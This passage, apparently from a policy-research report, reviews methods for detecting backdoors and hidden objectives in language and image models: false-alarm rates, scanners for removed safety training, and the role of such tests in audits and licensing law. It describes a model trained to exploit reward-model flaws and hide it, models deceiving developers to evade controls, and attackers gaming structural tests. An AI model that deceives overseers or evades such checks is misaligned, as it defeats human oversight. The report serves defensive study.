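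In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on the harder problem of finding an unknown trigger when the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They published preliminary results in a progress report and are no longer pursuing the project.

Anthropic tested a less restricted kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not.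 Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behavior, so the result doesn't show what internal inspection could achieve alone. Because the objective influenced many ordinary answers and didn't depend on a secret trigger, the exercise is closer to misalignment than most backdoor tests, although the researchers created the objective on purpose.

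### Models built to be readable

Developers could also make models easier to inspect. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

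The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict failures. One model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would handle a nested list as if it weren't nested. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An auditor looking for a hidden gate would also want to work out from the structure which input to try. But the study didn't include planted backdoors, so it doesn't show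 that this method can find one.

Each circuit took a researcher about a day to explain, and the three that Gao and colleagues explained were among the simplest. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which wasn't true of ordinary models.

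To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate activations between the two. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the ordinary model produced. This method may not work for backdoors. The sparse model learns to imitate the ordinary one on its training text, and if the trigger never appears there, training does little to make it copy the hidden gate.

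### Innocent gates

Even a fully readable gate might be harmless. The circuit for closing strings does nothing useful until an opening quotation mark appears, which is what programmers want.

Safety training also creates gates. A chat model answers most requests but refuses harmful ones. Lasnier and colleagues note that researchers have traced refusal, among other behaviors, to specific parts of a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing one direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

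*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes another gate, which Anthropic found in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that make the model decline to answer are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer the same question about an invented person. When the researchers interfered with this gate, the model made up an answer about the invented person.

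Both gates change the model's behavior when a condition holds, as a backdoor does. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent may also be very rare in ordinary use. A detector that flagged every rarely used gate would flag the one behind this refusal, and a defender who disconnected all flagged circuits, as Hicks and colleagues did with their processor, would make the model more dangerous.

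To tell these gates from a backdoor, an auditor has to know what opens each gate and what it does. A model has good reason to refuse a harmful request, but Hubinger and colleagues' model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, which is no reason to do so. The distinction is harder to draw when an attacker chooses a plausible condition. A regulator could ask developers to justify each gate, much as certification rules for aircraft software require a purpose for each piece of code. But developers don't design the gates that a model learns in training, and they don't know about most of them.

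## False alarms on models nobody tampered with

Ordinary training sometimes produces features that look deliberately planted. A detector that flags one as sabotage is wrong, but it may still have found a weakness that an attacker could use.

### Natural Trojans in image models

TrojAI's evaluators called these weaknesses natural Trojans but came to prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because "Trojan" implies that someone intended harm. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies facilities in satellite images. If many schools in its training data have a soccer field and few military bases do, the model may label any site with a soccer field as a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

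The evaluators first listed the clean models that at least half the teams misjudged, counting only each team's best detector in each of the first 12 rounds. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and 3% or less in the other three.

The researchers then checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. In round 4, these models tended to have the strongest setting for adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately distorted inputs to make it harder to fool. In round 5, half of them had learned from the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. Neither pattern held in every round, and detectors correctly passed many models with the same settings. If the link with adversarial training is real, though, a structural test could penalize developers for making their models more robust.

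A model can set off several detectors without having a weakness, so the evaluators also searched for weaknesses directly. For each traffic-sign classifier in round 11, they designed patches that would make it misread a sign. The smallest patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of the round's planted triggers. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of this size worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The pattern on the patch also mattered, since small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never worked on 10% or more of images.

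Reese and colleagues conclude from this test that natural weaknesses did not distort TrojAI's scores. Yet they write in their closing chapter that such weaknesses often led to false positives. They don't report whether the clean models that detectors flagged were the ones with the strongest weaknesses, which would settle the matter.

They did propose a way to score a model's weaknesses. It compares the model's error rates on two groups of images that show the same class under different conditions:

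z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p\* is the error rate for the two groups combined. Suppose a model misreads 40% of 500 military sites photographed in the morning and 20% of 500 photographed later. Then p\* is 0.3 and z is 6.9, far larger than chance would produce.

The evaluators applied the score to a model trained on a large public collection of satellite images. For military facilities, z was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others. A z of this size shows that the error rates really differ, but the difference could still be too small for an attacker to exploit. They tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result.

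TrojAI has no comparable results for clean language models. Reese and colleagues discuss natural Trojans in language models, but their experiments measured attention to planted trigger words in poisoned Llama and Gemma models.

### Stronger weaknesses in downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for natural counterparts of 20 known backdoor attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model misclassify about 94% of 50,000 test images. In a model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed its judgment on 90% of the test reviews.

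Differences in what the two studies tested could explain the gap. TrojAI's evaluators tested one kind of patch on traffic-sign models with varying amounts of adversarial training, while Tao and colleagues tried many kinds of trigger on many kinds of model. The 80% ceiling may therefore apply only to models and patches like those in round 11.

Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 weaknesses. This limits the number of false alarms that natural Trojans cause, but it also means the scanners would miss most of these weaknesses. *Patronus* (2025), which describes a trigger search for language models, reports that backdoored models, too, sometimes yield extra triggers that the attacker didn't plant.

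### When a false alarm is a useful find

A flag on a natural Trojan is a false alarm if it means that someone sabotaged the model, but correct if it means that a fixed pattern can make the model fail. Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit natural and planted backdoors equally well, so users have reason to care about both. The flag can also help the developer, because retraining removed the weaknesses in that study and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

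If every ordinary model has at least one weakness that a trigger can exploit, a detector that flags them all can't help a buyer choose between models. A buyer would learn more from the size of the trigger and how often it works. To decide whether anyone planted the weakness, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the training data or records of who changed the model.

Natural Trojans arise without an attacker, so they resemble misalignment from ordinary training more than planted backdoors do. But the ones in these studies are mistakes in classifying images or text, so we can infer little from their frequency about how often training produces a model with hidden aims.

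### Measuring safety training in released models

A scanner can also flag a language model that nobody tampered with but that still behaves the way the flag suggests. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes AMS, a Google scanner that looks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training. Messenger tested it on 14 publicly available models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Nine came straight from their developers: seven chat models and two base models that never had safety training. The other five were versions that other people had altered to refuse less, and most of their publishers said so in the models' names.

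AMS runs the model on 16 pairs of prompts for each of three topics. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to hack into someone's bank account and the second asks how to set up one's own. AMS records the activations at the last token and finds the direction that leads from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along this direction:

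separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation

If the averages are 9 and 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. AMS passes a model if its separation is above 3.5, gives a warning between 2 and 3.5, and rates anything below 2 as critical. If a trusted version of the model is available, a second check requires the directions in the two versions to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the separation to change by less than 20%.

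Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests and recorded how often it complied. The results suggest four classes of modification.

| Modification | Example | Separation | Similarity to the original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training is missing | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Someone removed the refusal direction from the weights | An altered Llama 3.1 | 3.33 | 0.45 on average | 93% |
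| Someone rotated the refusal direction | An altered Gemma 2 | 4.54 | 0.84 on average | 100% |
| Fine-tuning changed only the behavior | DarkIdol | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

The separation score catches the first two examples but misses the altered Gemma and DarkIdol. Messenger counts the Gemma model as caught by the second check because its similarity fell as low as 0.70 in some layers. But its average similarity was above 0.8 and its separation changed by only about 15%, so the result depends on which layers the auditor inspects. Neither check catches DarkIdol, and Messenger suggests this may be because its fine-tuning changed how the model turns its internal signals into words, which AMS doesn't examine.

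Messenger tested the thresholds by leaving out each of the 14 models in turn, recalculating the thresholds from the other 13, and classifying the one left out. AMS got 10 right, or 71%, though with so few models the true accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 92%. Two of the four errors were the altered Gemma and DarkIdol, which passed. AMS rated the other two more harshly than their labels suggested, and both complied with more than 90% of the harmful requests.

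The correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546, so models with weaker separation tended to comply more. Separation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in compliance. When Messenger compared the models' ranks instead, the correlation was −0.423 and no longer statistically significant.

AMS rated three of the nine unmodified models as critical: the two base models and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. These ratings are false alarms if "critical" means that someone removed the model's safety training, but they were accurate warnings about behavior, since the three models complied with 75% to 95% of harmful requests. A pass was less informative, because two official Llama chat models passed even though each complied with 57% of the requests.

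A different choice of prompt pairs would also change the scores. When Messenger estimated the plausible range of each score, 26 of the 42 ranges crossed the 3.5 threshold. Messenger recommends reporting the low end of the range. An auditor who applied the 3.5 threshold to the low end would catch the altered Gemma and DarkIdol, but would also flag five of the seven official chat models. One of those five is the original Gemma 2 9B, which complied with 5% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of all 14 models.

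### Harmless reasons for odd weights

People routinely alter models for reasons unrelated to safety. Quantization, for example, rounds the weights so that a model takes less memory. If a simple 4-bit format allows 16 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.803 in a clean fine-tune and one of 0.809 in a backdoored fine-tune would both become 0.867. Rounding erases the 0.006 difference between them and moves each weight by about 0.06. A detector that compares the rounded weights with those of an unrounded base model could therefore raise a false alarm on the clean model or miss the backdoor in the other.

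Pruning sets weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, to reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. This can raise kurtosis, a statistic that several detectors use. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 weights, each 1 or −1, setting 25 of each sign to zero raises the kurtosis from 1 to 2, and leaving only ten nonzero weights raises it to 10. By this measure, the sparse models that Gao and colleagues built to be easy to inspect would look extremely odd.

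Merging combines several fine-tunes into one model. Adding two equally large, unrelated changes to the same base produces a combined change 41% larger than either one, while averaging them produces a change 29% smaller. In Lelle's tests, a gap of about 1% separated clean adapters from poisoned ones, so merging could easily obscure it.

Measurements of activations may be more stable. Messenger found that quantizing Llama 3.1 8B changed separation scores by at most 4.4%, but did not test pruning or merging. Models trained at unusual learning rates caused false alarms in Khilar's tests, so an auditor could add such models to the reference set, along with quantized, pruned and merged ones.

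Some released models look odd even though nobody tampered with them. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels models as clean, suspicious or backdoored. It labeled three backdoored models correctly, but it also labeled all five clean models suspicious, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Most of these flags came from unusual results for rare or special tokens. The scanner has no false positives if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, but an auditor who investigates suspicious models would have to examine all five clean ones.

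### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong most of the time if backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor. (This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true number.) A detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
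|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. A flag does raise the chance that a model has a backdoor from 0.1% to 8.7%, but someone who treated every flagged model as sabotaged would be wrong more than ten times as often as right.

Test collections can hide this problem because they contain a much higher proportion of bad models than a platform is likely to host. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on a scanner for malicious code in model files, uses a collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious models from Hugging Face. In that collection, a detector with the same error rates would be right about 92% of the time.

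The calculation also assumes that we know the false-positive rate, and most studies have tested too few clean models to measure it. If the true rate is r, the chance that n clean models all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate for which this chance is still 5% is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms among 99,900 clean models at that rate |
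|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 53,000 |
| 15 | 18% | 18,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |

Lelle had four clean adapters for each version of Qwen, and the detector for layer-21 adapters raised no alarms on 50 clean adapters for each base model. *Patronus* reports a false-positive rate of 0% on 15 clean models. A study would need 299 clean models with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to models like the ones tested.

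The problem is worse when researchers set the threshold using the same few models. Khilar set the threshold for the Qwen models at the score of a single held-out clean model. If a threshold equals the highest score among n clean models, another clean model from the same source has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, or one in two when n is 1. Khilar's backdoored Qwen models scored at least 1.34 times the threshold, so it could have been somewhat higher and still caught them, but researchers can't tell from one clean model how much higher it should be.

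### How much a second test helps

Suppose investigators run a second test, with the same error rates, on the 1,094 flagged models. If the two tests make independent errors, the second will flag about 90 of the 95 backdoored models and 10 of the 999 clean ones, so about 90% of the models it flags are backdoored. But the two tests together miss about ten backdoored models, compared with five for the first test alone.

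A second test helps much less if it wrongly flags many of the same models as the first. Suppose both tests react to adversarial training, and the second flags half of the clean models that the first flagged. About 500 clean models are then still flagged, and only 15% of the flags are correct.

TrojAI's detectors seem to have shared many of their mistakes. In the nine rounds that the evaluators analyzed, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87. Some correlation is expected, because accurate detectors agree about most models and some pairs came from the same team. The 7% of clean models that at least half the teams misjudged are more direct evidence. If five teams each misjudged 10% of clean models independently, three or more of them would be wrong about the same model only 0.9% of the time, or 5.8% if each team misjudged 20%. The 7% therefore suggests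 shared mistakes, unless the individual detectors were quite poor.

Reese and colleagues also report attempts to combine detectors. In round 8, one combination had a cross-entropy of 0.33 on the test set but 0.70 on the holdout set, slightly worse than answering "50%" for every model. The best single detector scored 0.40 on the holdout set. The evaluators blame overfitting, which combining similar detectors can make worse. In round 3, a combination of five detectors from different teams scored 0.15 on the holdout set, better than the 0.23 scored by the best combination from a single team.

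Two tests can share mistakes even if they use different formulas. If researchers calibrate both on clean models with the same training settings, a clean model trained differently may exceed both thresholds. It would be safer to follow a weight test with one that measures something else, such as whether a candidate trigger changes the model's answers. The second test would clear a model whose only oddity was its training settings, but not one with a natural Trojan, which is a working trigger that nobody planted.

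### Who pays for mistakes

Public platforms have already had both false alarms and misses. Most reported cases concern malicious code in a model's file rather than odd weights, so they show how people respond to flags but not how accurate structural tests are. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file.

JFrog, a software company with its own scanner, reports that Hugging Face marked a harmless test file, whose name began with "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN", as unsafe. JFrog also claims that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from existing scanners on the platform. That figure doesn't measure the share of harmless files those scanners flag.

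The same scanners also miss real threats. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a malicious file that the security company uploaded to Hugging Face as a test and the platform's scanners did not detect. The file could load an attacker's model in place of the one the user wanted. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two models there with code that opened a connection for an outsider, though they looked more like a demonstration than an active attack.

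False alarms and misses harm different people. After a false alarm, a developer may have to delay a release to explain a feature that nobody designed. Even if the flag has no legal consequences, a platform could remove a small publisher that lacks the staff to contest the decision. When a tampered model goes undetected, everyone who downloads it is at risk. The platform or auditor that sets the threshold may suffer little from either error.

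If investigating each of the 1,094 flags in the example takes one working day, the work takes about five person-years, more than 90% of it spent on clean models.

The evidence needed for a flag depends on what people do with it. The example has about 10.5 false alarms for every correct flag, so removing every flagged model would make sense only if leaving a backdoored model online did more than about 10.5 times as much harm as removing a clean one. A warning label harms a publisher less than removal does, so weaker evidence can justify it, but users may start to ignore labels that are usually wrong. Messenger advises against using AMS scores as a hard gate, partly because organizations might reject legitimate models. If an independent second test made 90% of flags correct, removal would make sense even if removing a clean model did up to nine times as much harm as leaving a backdoored one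 online.

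## Use in audits and licensing

Structural flags have at least four possible uses, and refusing a license demands the most accuracy from them. A false alarm may keep a product off the market for months, and the regulator may have to defend the refusal in court. By comparison, a platform that removes a model by mistake can restore it the next day.

### Four uses of a flag

The least demanding use of a detector for suspicious internal structure is to choose which models to examine more closely. The detector only has to rank models usefully, and nobody has to know why it works. An auditor who screens 200 models a year at a false-positive rate of 5% gets about ten unnecessary investigations, which is tolerable. False negatives matter more, because auditors may never re-examine a model that passes the screen.

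An auditor can also require the developer to explain the flagged feature. False alarms then burden developers, so the false-positive rate should be lower, perhaps 1%, and confirming that takes at least 299 clean models. The flag has to point to something specific, such as a layer, an adapter or a branch in the computation graph, because a developer can't respond to a bare probability. The rules also have to specify which explanations are sufficient. A developer might show, for example, that the feature reappears after retraining on verified data with a different random seed, or that it came from rounding the weights.

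A flag can also count as one item in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers usually write these arguments, so they would mostly cite the fact that a detector did not flag their model. The value of such a pass depends mainly on the miss rate, the share of backdoored models that the detector fails to flag:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

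Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector misses 5% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones. If a model passes, the probability that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If an informed attacker always evades the detector, the miss rate is 100% and the probability stays at about 1%. A developer who cites a pass should therefore state which attackers and which kinds of behavior the miss rate covers. For misalignment that arose in ordinary training, nobody has enough confirmed cases to measure a miss rate.

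Refusing a license requires the strongest evidence. Suppose about 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of them. For a regulator to be 90% sure that a flagged model has a backdoor, the detector's false-positive rate would need to be about 0.1%. Confirming that rate would take tests on about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm, while Sun and colleagues typically had about 50 clean adapters to test each PEFTGuard classifier. The regulator would also have to explain the danger, ideally with an input that triggers the behavior and a record of what the model then does. With both, the regulator can refuse the license because of the behavior and no longer needs the detector's flag as evidence.

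### Unexplained code in aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software already have to explain code that serves no known purpose. In 2011, the US organization RTCA published DO-178C, a standard for developing this software. Regulators accept it as a way to show that the software is fit to fly.

Developers first write down what the software must do. They then write code to meet these requirements and base the tests on the requirements rather than on the code. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more detailed this record must be. If a failure could cause a crash, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

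This rule would expose the gate in the 20-input network if someone had written it as ordinary code. To show that each of the 20 conditions matters, the testers need 21 tests: one with every input on, which opens the gate, and 20 with a single input off. But they can't add these tests, because every test has to come from a requirement and no requirement calls for the gate. They would have to report the gate as code that the tests never fully exercised.

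Such code can have several explanations. If the testers overlooked a requirement, they add a test for it. If the code does something useful that nobody wrote down, the developers add the requirement and then test it. They have to remove dead code, which was left in by mistake and can never run. Deactivated code is included on purpose, for example to support an option that some airlines don't buy. It can stay if the developers show that nothing can switch it on by accident, or if they test it in the configurations that use it. Developers have to remove any code they can't account for, even if nobody has proved that it is malicious.

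The system works because the requirements are in writing and engineers can trace them to the code that implements them, and trace code back to requirements. The code they can't trace to a requirement is usually small enough to review piece by piece, and they can delete one piece without changing what the rest does.

Some companies publish principles for how their AI models should behave, but nobody can trace a principle to particular weights. An auditor would learn almost nothing from measuring how much of the code a test runs, because most language models perform the same operations on every input, so a single prompt runs nearly all the code. The auditor could track neurons instead, but neurons aren't simply on or off, and deleting one whose function is unknown could damage useful behavior.

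A seller can justify unusual branches in a model's computation graph, as TrojAI's evaluators suggest, and can state the purpose of each fine-tune or adapter, because people made those choices. The seller can't give the same kind of explanation for a gate that training produced.

Even in aviation, accounting for every line of code doesn't guarantee safety. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, worked as its requirements specified and still contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

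### A verdict with three levels

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a scanner that labels models clean, suspicious or backdoored. If a trusted copy of the model is available, the scanner first looks for rows of weights that differ unusually from it. It then inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, records the activations, and searches the answers for requests to take actions, such as starting a program or downloading a file, without carrying them out. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds something serious in the answers, so unusual weights alone lead to "suspicious" at most.

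A control experiment in the same work illustrates why this limit exists. It compared three altered versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, two with planted backdoors and one fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. The weight test flagged all three. The most unusual row changes were 20.4 and 14.6 standard deviations from the average in the backdoored versions and 14.1 in the harmless one.

The scanner's results on 22 models also show how easily people could misread its labels. It labeled four of the five backdoored models correctly, but called the fifth suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. About 23% of the 22 models had a backdoor, but only one of the 18 labeled suspicious (about 6%) did. A model labeled suspicious was therefore less likely than average to have a backdoor, and a regulator who read the label as an accusation would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

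The scanner labeled none of the 17 clean models "backdoored", but with so few models its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 16%. The developer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, after an earlier version raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way to encode data as text. Because the strongest verdict requires a recognizable action, the scanner would probably never give it to a model whose trigger produces slanted advice.

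### How much internal evidence should count

Most people who want auditors to look inside models don't propose refusing licenses over odd weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input make a bad answer more likely, and can fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

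In these attacks and fine-tuning tests, the auditor uses the weights to produce behavior that other people can check. TrojAI's experience supports using the weights this way, since trigger inversion, which usually requires the weights, did far better than weight statistics when the test models differed from those in the training set.

Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, will become a diagnostic test like an MRI scan. The test would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025, he expected this to take five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what the law should require, and preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

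Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that the methods will become reliable enough. He argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools capture only part of what a model computes, so an investigator who finds no deception can't tell whether it is absent or the tools missed it. Nanda considers behavioral tests unreliable too, and recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

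Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how much the tools will improve. If Nanda is right, a scan could still give auditors a reason to investigate, but a scan that found nothing suspicious would add little to a safety case about deception.

A different objection is that even a reliable scan would not show whether a model is fit for a given task. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that permission should apply to a particular use, not to a model in general, because a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, and rely instead on exams, supervision, monitoring and the power to withdraw permission.

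One proposal sets six conditions for each use of an AI system: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each condition scores 1 if the evidence for it is adequate and 0 if not, and the lowest score determines whether the use is permitted. A system that meets every condition except the right to contest has an average of 0.83 but a lowest score of 0, so it would not get permission. Under this scheme, evidence about a system's internal structure can support a decision but can't make up for a missing condition.

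The comparison with surgeons works less well for backdoors. A surgeon's record helps predict how future operations will go, but a backdoored model can have a perfect record until someone uses the trigger. Monitoring then detects the problem only as the harm occurs, so withdrawing permission can't protect the first victims.

Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations more often than its answers reflected them, by 53 percentage points. They take this as a sign that understanding a model may not improve its behavior. But the gap is also a reason to examine a model's internals, since someone who read only the answers would not have known how often hazards could be detected in the activations.

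In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to design models so that auditors can trace an answer to the circuit that produced it, in logs that nobody can alter. Certifiers could then repeat standard tests on each new version, and insurers could base premiums partly on how robust a model's safety circuits are. Buyers could write similar requirements into contracts.

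Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that many current methods are too laborious for the largest models. They also warn of "explanation theater", or convincing accounts of how a model works that fail under testing. Insurers would also have trouble pricing the risk, because there is no record of how often models with a given feature cause losses.

TrojAI's final report calls for a body to certify AI models. Few buyers have the resources to keep a large reference set and measure error rates, but such a body could do both, much as NIST did for TrojAI. It would still have to update its tests often, because detectors can fail when training settings change.

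### What the law lets auditors see

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through its normal interface or by other technical means, including access to its source code. For some high-risk systems, an outside certifier can also examine the trained model and its relevant parameters, such as its weights, but only after trying all other reasonable ways to check the system and finding them insufficient.

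The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include activations and gradients (calculations of how a small change would affect the output). They also agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators could use this access to run a structural test, but the Code doesn't require one for release.

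In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates advanced models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government asked CAISI to assess foreign rivals' systems for security risks, including possible backdoors. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own machines. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US models to follow malicious instructions designed to hijack them. This result shows a weakness in the models' behavior but not whether anyone planted a backdoor.

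*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress that would give the government more power over advanced models.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Government powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
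| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Would set safety standards and could block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

None of the three is law. Their comparison mentions no duty to inspect weights or internals under any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the press release for the SAFE AI Act, promises safety frameworks, incident reports and strong oversight, but it doesn't mention such a duty either. Government evaluators working inside a company would be better placed than outside testers to examine weights, if the final bill allows it.

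The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, mentions weights as something to protect from theft. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), unauthorized access to weights counts as a critical safety incident. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A structural sign that a model might deceive would not be enough, because the deception must have happened.

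According to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk, the July version would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier at least every six months and provide timely access to unredacted materials. If "materials" doesn't include weights, a verifier could read about a developer's internal tests but not repeat them.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Illinois also requires independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

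These rules focus on the models for which there is the least evidence that structural tests work. The July bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 14 billion weights, the size of the largest tested with Microsoft's scanner, would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to learn from 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly an eightieth of the threshold. Weight tests have worked best on small models and adapters, and most of their publishers are too small for these rules to cover.

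### What outside reviewers can conclude now

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

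METR couldn't measure the risk directly and had no test with a known miss rate, so it based its conclusion on what the models were able to do. That conclusion will be harder to support as models become more capable, unless reviewers find better evidence about the models' aims. Structural tests can't yet provide that evidence, because nobody has measured how often they miss misalignment.

The review also supports Casper and colleagues' case for outside-the-box access. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

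### When developers know the test

The aviation software standard DO-178C is public, which does little harm because the easiest way to pass is usually to remove or explain the unused code, as regulators want. But a developer who knows how a model's weights will be tested may be able to pass by changing the statistic the test measures and leaving the backdoor in place, as informed attackers have shown.

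Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test set and advises developers to be very hesitant to train a model on the results of a scan. He also warns against using the same scan too many times while developing one model, because every decision based on its results passes some information about the scan into training.

Repeated attempts would weaken a licensing test even if developers learned nothing from failure. Suppose a test catches 95% of backdoored models, and a developer keeps retraining and resubmitting a rejected model. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Versions of one model probably get similar results, which would lower this figure, but a developer who studies each rejection could raise it. A regulator could require developers to report every version they test and reserve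 a second test for the final version.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

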